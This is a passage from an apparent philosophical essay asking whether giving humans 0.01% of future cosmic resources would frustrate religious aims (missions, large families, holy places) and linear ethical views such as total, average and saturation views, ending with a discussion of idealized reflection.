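Many fast-growing communities have large families because they believe God wants them to, and other religious aims can sound just as open-ended. If believers needed resources in proportion to such aims, policy (C), which gives humans 0.01% of everything, would be terrible for them. Bostrom and Shulman want religious values to have some influence on the future, but they don't discuss what any particular religion would need. Most of the aims below need very little matter or energy and depend instead on things such as permission to preach or control of one hill in Jerusalem.

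### Preaching to every person

At the end of Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells his followers to "make disciples of all nations", an instruction that Christians call the Great Commission. The Islamic counterpart is *da'wa*, the duty to invite others to the faith.

Some Christians think the Great Commission can be completed. Earlier in Matthew, Jesus predicts that all nations will hear the gospel "and then the end will come", and missionaries who take this literally keep lists of the peoples who haven't heard it yet. They could finish without leaving Earth. Other Christians think every new person must hear the message, so the work lasts as long as people have children. That doesn't take many resources either, since each generation can teach the next.

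Neither duty requires the missionary to succeed. In the Qur'an, God tells Muhammad that he is there to remind people, not to control them, and rules out compulsion in religion. Missionaries need permission to speak and listeners who are free to answer, and owning ten thousand times as many galaxies wouldn't give them either in someone else's galaxy.

But if the mission extended to digital minds, a missionary who wants as many converts as possible might do better under (C) than under (A), where humans own everything. On Bostrom and colleagues' figures, there could be 10^27 digital minds for every human, so converting one in every 10^23 would produce as many believers as a universe of devout humans.

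A missionary who wants *everyone* to believe has a share-based aim, and could fail badly under (C) even if every human converted. But a human share of 1% or 10% would hardly help, because nearly all minds would still be digital.

Digital minds might also be hard to persuade. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems trained to predict accurately might conclude that some core factual dogmas are false, and that believers might respond by demanding AI built to believe them. They also expect it to become possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause. A religion that counted such minds as converts would have a linear aim after all, limited only by its hardware. That would be a strange way to carry out either duty, since a mind that can't refuse an invitation hasn't really accepted it. (A Calvinist, who believes that God alone decides who will have faith, might worry less about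 the refusal, but would hardly let engineers do the deciding.)

### Whether AI could be evangelized or baptized

Theologians disagree about whether a mission to all persons would include AI, mainly because they disagree about consciousness. In Firebrand's *Sanctifying Silicon & Baptizing Bots*, Peter Bellini, a professor of evangelization, argues that consciousness is a gift from God that engineers cannot reproduce. He concludes that a machine would have no self, soul or free will, and that evangelizing it "would be impossible". The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel also thinks AI cannot be conscious in the way humans are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*.

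Bellini relies heavily on the fact that nobody can explain how a physical brain gives rise to experience. This argument is weaker than it looks, because parents can't explain it either, yet they produce conscious children. Bellini could reply that God gives each child its consciousness, but then it's hard to see why God couldn't give consciousness to a machine.

In *Could Robots Become Religious?*, Dorobantu (2024) takes roughly that view. If God is free and wants a relationship with humans, God would presumably want one with any other creature that could respond. Dorobantu thinks such a creature would have to be sentient and understand right and wrong, and might also need to be vulnerable and mortal. He still doubts that AI will take up religion, because human religion grew out of bodies, needs and an evolutionary history that AI doesn't share.

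AI developers have started asking similar questions. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) reports that about 15 Christian leaders spent two days at the AI company Anthropic in March 2026 and discussed whether its chatbot Claude could be a "child of God". Chris Olah, who leads a research team at Anthropic, has since said his team keeps finding internal states in the company's models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he doesn't know what this means.

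Even a conscious machine might not need saving. Patheos' *So should we baptize machines?* relays the argument that machines wouldn't have inherited original sin, and that Christ came "for us men". (The post attributes this phrase to the Athanasian Creed, but it comes from the Nicene Creed.) The Southern Baptist Convention went further in 2019, when it denied that anyone could or should assign human worth or moral agency to a technology. On these views, the Great Commission applies only to humans, so leaving 10^58 digital minds unbaptized would not be a failure to fulfill it.

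Benek (2015), a pastor, disagrees in *All Christians Believe in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that Christ came to redeem all of creation, so a self-aware AI could take part in that redemption. Pope Francis suggested at a mass in 2014 that he wouldn't turn away a Martian who asked for baptism. Mind Matters' *Do Churches Need a Catechism for Robots?* objects to applying this remark to computers and asks why a computer should need salvation any more than a horse, though the Martian in Francis's example, unlike a horse, asks for baptism.

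Other traditions have more room for non-human believers. In the Qur'an, a group of jinn, invisible beings whom God made from fire, hear a recitation and accept Islam. Da'wa, the call to Islam, is therefore not limited to humans in principle, though most Muslims don't expect a robot to profess the faith. Geraci (2024) notes in *Religion among Robots* that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori thought a robot could attain enlightenment, and that the Dalai Lama once allowed that a consciousness might be reborn in a computer. Engels mentions in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought* that South Korea's largest Buddhist order has ordained a humanoid robot called Gabi as a lay practitioner.

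Geraci can imagine missionary religions racing to convert AIs, though he would rather they didn't. Extra stars would not settle that contest, because two religions that each demand exclusive loyalty can't both have the same convert.

### Multiplying the faithful

In Genesis, God tells the first humans to "be fruitful and multiply". Ancient rabbis asked how many children this required, and the school of Hillel answered a son and a daughter, so the duty can be fully met. But Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher and jurist, added an ideal with no such limit. He wrote that a man who has fulfilled the duty should go on having children while he can, because whoever adds one soul to Israel has, as it were, built a world.

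Christians disagree in much the same way. In *God's Babies*, McKeown quotes one believer who thinks God wants big families and another who counts this "among the few divine commands that we have fulfilled". McKeown sides with the second and points out that Augustine and other early Christians preferred spiritual fruitfulness to biological fruitfulness.

The Quiverfull movement, a small network of conservative American Protestants, takes the command further than most. Its name comes from a psalm that compares sons to arrows and calls the man with a full quiver blessed. Members reject all birth control, and many have more than six children. Type Investigations (2006) estimated their number at between thousands and low tens of thousands of families.

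One of the movement's founding books, *A Full Quiver* (1989) by Rick and Jan Hess, contains two very different arguments. The religious argument is that God opens and closes the womb, so a couple should accept however many children he sends. By this argument, a couple who would accept twelve children but are sent only one have done everything God asked, and no amount of resources would help them do it better.

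The Hesses also calculated that if eight million Christian couples started having six or more children each, the Christian right could number 550 million within a century. The arithmetic is about right. The eight million couples would have 48 million children, 144 million grandchildren and 432 million great-grandchildren, and the last two generations come to 576 million. But the calculation assumes that all the descendants keep the faith and marry within it.

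The Hesses wanted those numbers in order to control Congress and hold boycotts large enough to frighten companies. That aim is share-based, as is the "200 Year Plan" of the pastor Doug Phillips, which The Herald describes as a scheme for an evangelical majority in the United States within six generations. Muhammad expresses another share-based aim in a well-known saying that urges men to marry fertile women so that his followers will outnumber other peoples. As with other rivalries between human groups, (C) matters only if digital minds are counted too, for example as voters in American elections.

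The believer who does lose badly is one who wants as many faithful humans as possible, whoever else exists, because that aim is linear.

### Endless posterity and endless worship

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has the most explicit teaching about unlimited descendants. In revelations from 1843 recorded in the church's scriptures, Joseph Smith promised faithful couples who marry under an eternal covenant "a continuation of the seeds forever and ever". Latter-day Saints call this eternal increase.

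This promise supports the objection less than it seems to, because the increase comes after the resurrection and couples qualify for it by keeping their covenants. In another of the church's scriptures, God describes creating "worlds without number", so a treaty about the stars within reach of Earth wouldn't limit the supply. Some members, including many in the Mormon Transhumanist Association, expect technology to help fulfill such promises. If they also expected the increase to use ordinary stars, they would want a lot of them. But even policy (A) couldn't provide for descendants forever, so these believers would have to rely on God for the rest under either policy.

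Continuous prayer takes few resources, since a few dozen people in a monastery can keep it up by taking turns. As with a cathedral, a larger share could keep it going for longer. Some believers have also sought to increase the amount of worship. In the 760s, Empress Shōtoku of Japan commissioned a million miniature wooden pagodas, each containing a printed Buddhist charm. If merit rises in proportion to the number of pagodas, humans could earn only one ten-thousandth as much under (C) as under (A).

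Yet religious texts often reject this kind of counting. The prophet Micah asks whether God would be pleased with "ten thousands of rivers of oil", and answers that God wants justice, mercy and humility. In Mark's Gospel, Jesus says that a poor widow who gave two small coins gave more than the rich donors, because she gave all she had. In a Buddhist story with much the same moral, a poor woman's lamp keeps burning after a king's many lamps have gone out. If a gift is measured by the share of their own wealth that people give, they can be just as generous with 0.01% of the universe as with all of it.

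*Answering Divine Love* starts from a scene in the Qur'an that raises the same issue. When God announces that he will create humans, the angels, who already worship him flawlessly, ask why he would want creatures who cause bloodshed. If God had only wanted more worship, he could have created more angels.

### Holy places

The Temple Mount in Jerusalem covers about 15 hectares. Jews revere it as the site of their two ancient Temples. Muslims call it al-Haram al-Sharif, and it contains the Dome of the Rock and Al-Aqsa Mosque. Some Jews would mourn if nobody ever built a Third Temple there, and Muslims would mourn if anyone destroyed their shrines to make room for it.

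More resources would not give humanity a second Temple Mount. Maimonides ruled that the altar has one exact location, which nobody may ever change, so even a perfect replica on another planet would be useless. Humans would have the same dispute over the site under (A) as under (C). To provide for holy places, (C) only has to include Earth in the human share, which would leave the digital minds with almost as much as before.

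Crowding is a related problem at Mecca. Every Muslim who is able must make the pilgrimage once, but fewer than two million people a year now do so. At that rate, today's two billion Muslims would need over a thousand years. A larger human population would lengthen the queue, so pilgrims have some reason to prefer (C), although the Qur'anic duty applies only to people who can make the journey.

### Could believers accept a limit?

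Several traditions contain reasons to stop. In Exodus, the Israelites bring so many gifts for building the tabernacle, their portable shrine, that Moses orders them to stop. They also have to rest every seventh day, however much work remains. In a saying of Muhammad that treats endless wanting as a human failing, someone with a valley of gold would want a second, and only the dust of the grave would fill his mouth.

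Not all of these texts apply to missions. A preacher can be content with little for himself and still want to reach everyone. Paul wrote that he had learned to be content whether he was well fed or hungry, but he also planned to take the gospel to Spain.

Stewardship, the idea that people manage what belongs to God, can support expansion. In the parable of the talents, a master punishes a servant for burying the money entrusted to him instead of putting it to work. But the master uses the same words to praise the servant who turned two talents into four and the one who turned five into ten. By that standard, humans with a small share of resources could be good stewards if they used it well.

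The best religious reason for a missionary to accept a limit probably comes from Paul, who wrote that he planted and Apollos, a fellow preacher, watered, "but God gave the increase". If God is responsible for how many people convert, a missionary can do everything required and leave the number to God. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) cites a nearby verse from the same letter and calls for accepting human limitations "as a natural and positive reality".

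Believers might still object to a limit that digital minds impose on them. A Quiverfull pastor with eleven children told Type Investigations that he doesn't worry about using up the Earth, because God will provide a new one. Someone with that attitude wouldn't feel bound to conserve a small share, but would have little reason to fight for a larger one. Many believers may care more about freedom than about the size of their share. In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024) describes a good future in Islamic terms as one where individuals and communities can still say no to AI. They could do that on a single planet if others respected their decision.

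### Do believers really count?

A religious critic could say that this way of thinking misreads faith by treating obedience as production. Some Quiverfull women make the same complaint about their own movement. Dawn Irons, who could no longer have children after an illness, objected to members who treat the number of children as a measure of holiness. Becca Campos, who worked for Irons's ministry, thought some people were "making an idol" of large families. Like Irons and Campos, a couple in Georgia weren't trying to maximize anything, and they went further, saying there was really no reason to live this way apart from God's word.

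The criticism is right about many believers, but some believers do the counting themselves. Christianity Today's *Quiverfull* describes adherents who plan to win a war "by sheer numbers". Garrison, a mother of seven, told The Herald that she had planned for each of her children to have twelve of their own, giving her 84 grandchildren, all warriors for Christ.

Someone who cares how many souls are saved or lost still may not want the largest possible population. In Matthew, Jesus warns that the gate to life is narrow and that few find it. A Christian who takes this to mean that most people will be damned should expect each extra galaxy of humans to add more lost souls than saved ones.

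## Ethical views on which more good lives are always better

People who want civilization to expand often want it for the sake of the lives it would contain. The total view makes this an ethical principle by ranking outcomes by their sum of well-being. On this view, filling a second star system with happy people in the same way as the first adds exactly as much value. At large scales, where one region of the universe is much like another, value is therefore linear in resources.

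Forethought illustrates how much these views demand. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming nobody put the other galaxies to very good use.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* applies the same reasoning to time. By his estimate, each second of delay in settling our local supercluster loses the potential for over ten trillion human lives if everyone is biological, and for about 10^29 if people run on computers. He concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because delay loses only a small fraction of the future while extinction loses all of it. He thought that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

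Although Bostrom's two figures seem to count against policy (C), which gives humans 0.01% of all resources, the larger figure includes minds that run on computers, and this greatly affects who should object to the policy.

### Why impartial people would want humans to have less

Humans who hold the total view impartially aren't frustrated by a small human share, because well-off digital minds create the value they care about. To these humans, policy (C), which gives humanity that small share, is almost as good as policy (B), which gives digital minds everything. Policy (A), which gives humans everything, would be a disaster on their view unless humans used the resources to create digital minds.

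If anything, such a person would think the human share is too large. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, 0.01% of the reachable resources could support 10^31 biological humans or 10^54 digital minds, so each human life takes the place of 10^23 digital ones. Cutting the human share to a single galaxy would still leave about thirty stars for each person alive today, and would make room for nearly all of those 10^54 digital minds.

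Few people care only about the total. Suppose a woman puts half her weight on the total view and half on a comfortable life for herself. If the total view were an ordinary linear aim that only human resources could serve, she would rate (C) at about 50%. But digital minds also serve that aim, so under (C) she gets practically all of both.

She may also be unsure about the total view. Shulman and Bostrom think the most plausible response to such doubt is to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if one thinks that giving everything to super-beneficiaries would probably be better. Their view comes close to recommending (C).

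So the objection depends on there being people who value good lives in proportion to their number but place little value on the lives of digital minds. Such people exist, and their reasons differ considerably from one another.

### Counting only human lives

If only human lives count, (C) delivers 0.01% of what (A) could, as it does for a person who wants as many descendants as possible.

It's hard to reach this position from the total view. If a happy life makes the world better because of the happiness in it, the same happiness should count when it occurs in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a similar principle, that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They consider a defence of human privilege based on community, since most states already help their own citizens more than needier foreigners.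 But a digital mind that advises or assists someone may belong to that person's community more than a human on another continent does.

A person could instead say that they are loyal to their own species. This position is coherent, but it makes the aim partial to humans, so other parties have less reason to treat it as a moral demand on them.

Even then, uploading human minds to computers may matter more than the size of the share. The small share could support 10^54 uploaded human minds, 10^19 times as many as the entire reachable universe could support in biological form. A larger share could multiply the number of lives by 10,000 at most. Anyone who accepts an uploaded human as human therefore has far more to gain from uploading than from a larger share.

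(Some people think that only the interests of those who already exist count. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". This gives no support to the objection, because a few billion existing people can only use so much. It may give them a reason not to create super-beneficiaries in the first place, if doing so would harm them.)

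### Doubting that digital minds are conscious

Someone who is certain that no machine can be conscious will see (C) as a universe in which 99.99% of the resources produce no experience. The theologian Peter Bellini, who denies that a machine could have a self, would presumably see it this way.

Mere doubt has much less effect. Let p be the probability that digital minds are conscious, and let k be how many times more well-being they get from the same resources if they are. Taking humans' use of all the resources as 1, the expected value of (C) on the total view is

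0.9999 × p × k + 0.0001,

which is greater than 1 when p is more than about 1/k. In the earlier example where a given amount of energy supports 120 times as much digital life as human life, a person should prefer (C) if they think the chance of digital consciousness is above 0.8%. At 10^23 times as much, almost any doubt short of certainty would do. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle.

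A cautious person might refuse to stake nearly the whole universe on such a calculation, especially when p is tiny and the result depends entirely on k. Dividing resources more evenly would then be a reasonable hedge. But this objection is about a fact rather than an aim, and good evidence about consciousness could remove it. If the sceptics turned out to be right, much of the case for giving digital minds anything would also fail, though not all of it, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness.

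### Disagreeing about what to produce

Two people can agree that value is linear and that digital minds are conscious, yet disagree about what to fill the universe with. The first might want as much pleasure as possible, while the second thinks a life without knowledge, friendship or achievement is nearly worthless, however pleasant it feels. Today the disagreement hardly matters, since both would give a poor family money, medicine and schooling. But if technology could build minds to order, the first would want vast numbers of simple, blissful minds, which the second would consider a tremendous waste.

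Ethical views also differ on whether adding good lives always makes the world better. On critical-level views, adding a life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some level c, so the value of a population is its total well-being minus c for each member. If c is 2, adding a trillion digital minds with well-being of 1 makes the world worse by a trillion. A future that is very good on the total view could therefore be worse than an empty one on a critical-level view.

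How bad such disagreements are depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers the hypothesis that the best uses produce over a thousand times as much value as the average of the other likely, non-harmful ones. Some evidence favours this hypothesis. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would probably choose ten years as good as their best moments over a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, which suggests they don't think the best possible is a thousand times better, though they may just be unable to imagine it. Forethought is agnostic, which seems right because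 nobody has experienced anything close to the best possible.

Suppose the hypothesis is true and a hedonist thinks that producing pleasure is worth a thousand times as much as any other use of the same resources. If each group divides its resources equally among its members, the hedonist gets the following percentages of what they would get if everybody agreed with them.

| Humans who agree | Digital minds who agree | (A) | (C) |
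|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 100% | 0.11% |
| 1% | None | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.1% | 50% |

Whoever controls the 99.99% decides nearly everything. But the hedonist would do well under (A) only if other humans agreed with them, and humans have never agreed about what makes a life good. If 1% of humans and no digital minds supported the hedonist's view, raising the human share from 0.01% to 10% would raise the hedonist's share from 0.1% to 0.2%. Persuading one digital mind in a hundred would raise it to 1.1%.

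People with a linear view therefore have a reason to care a lot about what values digital minds have, and perhaps to bargain with those minds. They have a reason to want a larger human share only if they expect humans to agree with them more than digital minds do. Some people expect this. Forethought notes that if human values are distinctively important in some way, a future in which digital minds gradually outvote humans could lose almost everything worthwhile.

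### Preventing suffering elsewhere

A person whose main concern is suffering can make sure there is none in the human share, but has no control over the other 99.99%. If one in a billion billion of the 10^58 digital lives were miserable, there would be 10^40 miserable lives, a hundred thousand times the number of biological human lives that (A) could support.

More stars would not do much for someone who wants to prevent suffering. If humans held 10% and kept it free of suffering, the digital minds would still have 90%, and humans haven't always been careful about suffering themselves, as factory farms show. This person needs an enforceable rule that applies to everybody. The digital minds could follow such a rule with very little sacrifice, since they can flourish without creating miserable lives. Shulman and Bostrom think that limits on the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue" should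 be an important part of any compromise, even if humans have to give something up.

Some people with this concern would prefer that nobody settle other stars at all. (A), (B) and (C) all go against that preference, so giving humanity a larger share would not satisfy them either.

### Views with an upper limit

The total view has implications that many people find absurd. For example, it implies that we should prefer a one-in-100,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. One response is to bound the total view, so that value always rises with total well-being but never passes a ceiling.

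Forethought argues that most people with bounded views should behave as if their views were linear, so they may not be content with a small share. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, then anything humanity does changes the total only slightly, and over such a small range a smooth curve of value is almost a straight line.

The earlier bounded aim gets halfway to its ceiling at a millionth of the total. If its formula is applied to all the well-being in the universe, and the universe is otherwise empty, the small share of 0.01% still delivers 99% of the value that all the resources would. But if aliens already have 100 times as much well-being as all the reachable resources could produce, the universe is already extremely close to the ceiling, and we can add only a tiny amount however we use our resources. The small share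 then delivers 0.0101% of what all the resources would add, almost exactly as on a linear view.

The argument needs a lot of life that we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that the whole universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If life arises independently in many places, then at least 99% of it should be out of reach. But they are much less confident about aliens than about the animals of Earth's past, which by their estimate include at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals since the dinosaurs died out. Even 10^20 past animals would be very few compared with 10^35 future humans, let alone 10^58 digital minds. So without aliens, the curve still bends at the scale that matters for (C).

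This argument is also hard to use against (C). The aliens make a view linear only if their well-being counts, and a person who counts distant aliens will presumably count digital minds too. That person is impartial and has no complaint about a small human share. For a person who counts only humans, the aliens add nothing to the total, so the limit still has its usual effect and the small share could take them most of the way to it. The argument does imply that a small share would frustrate some people, such as those who would count a biological alien but are sure that computers feel nothing, though there are probably not many of them.

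### Limits on the difference humanity makes

It seems strange that the value of a human future should depend on distant aliens. A person can avoid this by putting the limit on the difference humanity makes, and so judging only what happens in our part of the universe. If the limit is low enough that a happy solar system gets most of the way to it, (C) is excellent.

On such views, an option can count as better even though it is worse in every relevant way. Suppose the universe beyond our reach contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. We can do nothing, or we can take an action that adds 11 units to the total if the rest of the universe contains 0 and subtracts 9 if it contains 10. Acting replaces an even chance of 0 or 10 with an even chance of 1 or 11, which is clearly better. But if the gains we make count for little after the first few units, while the losses we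 cause count in full, then doing nothing ranks higher.

Forethought also asks how such a view should combine good and bad things. One way is to apply the limit to goods and bads separately, then add the results. Suppose a utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and bads count in the same way as goods. If civilization then fills 10^22 stars and one of them is full of misery, that star cancels over half the value of all the others. Someone with this view hardly cares how many stars humans get but cares enormously about the worst one, so they object to (C) for the same reason as someone whose main concern is suffering.

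The other way is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the limit to what is left. That makes a great future much easier to achieve, but it gives strange results when the goods and bads are nearly equal. If galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of misery, the total value would be zero, and adding one happy solar system would turn the whole into a near-utopia. Forethought finds this implausible, but a small share does best on this version.

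### Averages and equality in a large universe

Some people who care about well-being don't add it up across lives. According to average utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, so population size has no value as such, and a small population of very happy people is ideal. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism ranks outcomes much as an additive view does when the background population, meaning the lives that would exist whatever we do, is large enough.

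The reason is simple arithmetic. If n background lives have average well-being c, and we add m lives with average a, the overall average changes by

m(a − c)/(n + m).

When n is far larger than m, this is approximately m(a − c)/n. Doubling the number of added lives then doubles the improvement, as it would on a critical-level view with the level set at c.

For example, suppose ten billion people have a well-being of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a trillion people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first option, no matter how many people the second adds. If there are also 10^17 other lives with an average well-being of 0, an average utilitarian prefers the second option, because the resulting average is about 75 times as high as under the first.

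Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views on which extra lives have diminishing value and for many egalitarian views. They find one exception, a view that gives people sharply less weight the better off they are relative to others. They call one of its implications "crazy": adding one person with an excellent life to a large background population can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate, if enough slightly better lives already exist.

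Despite these results, average utilitarians need not oppose (C). If the background consists mostly of short-lived small animals, c is probably near zero or slightly negative, and adding happy digital minds is very good. If it consists of flourishing alien civilizations, c could be higher than the well-being of any human, and each additional human life would make things worse. An average utilitarian who believed that would want humans to have as few stars as possible. If someone averages over humans alone, (C) barely lowers the average, since people with thousands of stars each can be about as happy as people with millions.

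### The value of variety

On nearly all of these views, the best use of a fixed amount of resources is to copy the most efficient kind of life as many times as possible. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) starts from the intuition that this would be a terrible loss. A world of endless identical lives seems worse than an equally large world of varied ones, even if every copy is slightly happier than the average life in the varied world.

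The proposed alternative treats all possible kinds of experience as a dark landscape. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area nearby, and happier experiences give more light. But each spot has a maximum brightness, so near-copies add less and less. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences, minus a similar total for bad ones. In a simplified version with nine kinds of life, no number of copies of one kind can be worth more than 6, while a world with every kind can approach 9.

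Forethought doesn't apply the saturation view to the division of resources, but the view has implications for giving humans a small share. On the total view, giving humans any resources only makes the outcome worse. On the saturation view, humans may add value by living kinds of lives that digital minds don't, while the last 0.01% of resources would add little to the kinds that digital minds already live. So (C) could be better than (B), at least if digital minds don't choose to live like humans.

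Whether humans should get more than 0.01% depends on how quickly the light levels off. Forethought thinks the light should increase almost linearly until the number of very similar experiences is large, and gives an example in which it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half brightness. For simplicity, we can count lives instead of experiences and suppose that all human lives are of one broad kind, which reaches half brightness at 10^36 lives. Even 10^35 biological humans would fall short of that, so for anyone who counts only human lives, the small share would deliver about 0.011% of what (A) could, barely more than on the total view. If half brightness instead takes 10^29 lives, the 10^31 humans that the small share could support would provide 99% of the possible light. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth, or how to measure the similarity of two experiences.

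The view has difficulty with suffering. If the badness of additional suffering levels off too, then adding more of one kind of torture hardly matters in a world that already contains enough of it. Forethought regards this as the strongest argument against the view. If the badness doesn't level off, many of the problems the view was meant to solve come back.

### What people think about adding happy lives

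Philosophers often assume that most people are neutral about creating happy people. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested this by asking 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives are neither good nor bad. Participants rated how adding one person would change that world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person, 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one, and 4.23 even for another neutral person.

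So people thought the happy person made the world better by about as much as the unhappy person made it worse. One of The Unjournal's evaluators, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in this result, because he expects people's answers to depend heavily on which populations they can choose between.

The study can't show that people's views are linear. That would require asking whether adding a million happy people is a million times as good as adding one, and people are bad at such questions. In an experiment on charitable giving, participants offered roughly the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

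An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, compared larger and smaller populations. Only 46% of participants thought a much larger population with excellent lives was better than one of ten billion, and the figure fell to 35% when the lives were merely good. Some participants worried about overpopulation, which wouldn't be a problem if each person had thousands of stars. Still, most people don't seem to hold the total view.

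People seem to give suffering more weight than happiness. When Caviola and colleagues asked what share of people would have to be happy for a world to be worth having, participants wanted about 75% if the happiness felt like falling in love and the misery felt like torture. When the two were mild and explicitly equal in intensity, the average was still 62%, although over a third of participants said that 50% or 51% was enough. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that when people were asked about pushing a button to create a new world, they wanted on average about a hundred happy lives for each unhappy one.

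Neither survey's questions distinguished human lives from digital ones. A participant who was glad about one more happy person might be just as glad about a happy digital mind, in which case (C) would give them far more of what they value than (A). Or they might have pictured a human without thinking about it.

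## Whether people would keep these aims after reflection

The third premise of the objection to policy (C), which gives humans 0.01% of all resources, is that people would keep their unlimited aims after careful reflection. If they would drop those aims, they would lose much less under (C) than it seems. For example, someone who pictures a human whenever they think of a happy life might change their mind after thinking about digital minds. Philosophers use the word *idealization* for working out what someone would want with full information, consistency and time to reflect. They disagree about how to do it and whether it gives a definite answer.

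### Fully informed advisers

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed judging what is good for a person by imagining a better-informed version of them. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings, and never chooses the wrong means to an end. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. (The facts about Lonnie's body make this true, and the imaginary adviser only helps us see it.)

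The test is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, because the two may need different things. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for example, since he already has it all. But this makes the test hard to use for judging (C). Suppose (C) is in force and a woman longs to fill a thousand galaxies with cathedrals. Her adviser knows that she will never get them and that the longing makes her miserable, and might well want her to want something else. That would be sensible advice, but it wouldn't show that she had lost little. A fair test must be based on what she would want before anybody divides up the resources. It must also cover what she wants for the world, whereas Railton's account concerns only what is good for her.

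Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked more broadly what a very powerful AI should do on humanity's behalf. He proposed that it act on what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. In one example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated less, as he wishes he did, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred doesn't include helping him kill Steve.

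He also names three things that can go wrong with such predictions:

- *spread*: a person could end up wanting very different things, and nobody can predict which;
- *muddle*: the person's wishes contradict each other, so that they will complain whatever happens;
- *distance*: the predicted wish is hard to explain to the person as they are now, or even incomprehensible to them.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the proposal to things that most existing humans would want after this process. That may be sensible for an AI that acts for everybody, but it would leave out the people the objection is about, because premise (3) can be true of a small minority.

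### Whether there is one informed standpoint

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati each argued that a fully informed adviser is impossible. Shemmer (2011) explains the argument in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* as follows. Knowing everything about a life includes knowing how it feels to the person living it, so comparing two very different lives would mean holding two conflicting points of view at once. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Anybody who could fully appreciate both would be too changeable to have a personality of their own on which to base a preference. An adviser comparing life in an Amish village with life on a ship between galaxies would have the same problem.

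Perhaps the adviser could live the lives one after another. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that outlines Sobel's argument, describes two ways of doing this. If the adviser remembers the earlier lives, they know too much to live the next one as its owner would. If they forget each life before starting the next, they produce a series of judgements that may contradict each other. The post replies that this matters only if the adviser must never make a mistake. Norlin suggests instead giving the adviser only as much information as the actual person is capable of having.

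That is enough for some of these questions, since a person can learn how little a distant descendant would resemble them without living a billion lives. It doesn't help when learning changes what the person cares about.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines such a case, in which a version of himself called "galaxy Joe" has full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can explain its appeal to ordinary Joe only by saying that it's a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe could create that world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith wonders what could make this warning true. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have turned into an alien who started out as Joe.

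Carlsmith finds problems with every method of picking the right way to reflect, so picking one may not settle whether people would keep these aims. Full information alone doesn't resolve conflicts between things a person wants as ends in themselves, and the person may reach different conclusions if they read the same books in a different order. (Railton concedes that his account relies on the order making no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".) Relying on the method a person currently favours is also a problem, because they may be torn between several or favour a bad one. Asking their idealized self which method is best is circular, because a successfully brainwashed person also approves of the brainwashing.

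Carlsmith concludes that imaginary selves are only advisers, and that each person must choose how much to listen to them. But he thinks these selves might still agree about some things. He is confident, for example, that no remotely plausible version of himself would devote everything to eating bricks. This suggests a modest test of premise (3): whether a person would keep an aim under nearly all the ways of reflecting they could take seriously. If they would keep it under some and drop it under others, there may be no fact about what they would "really" want.

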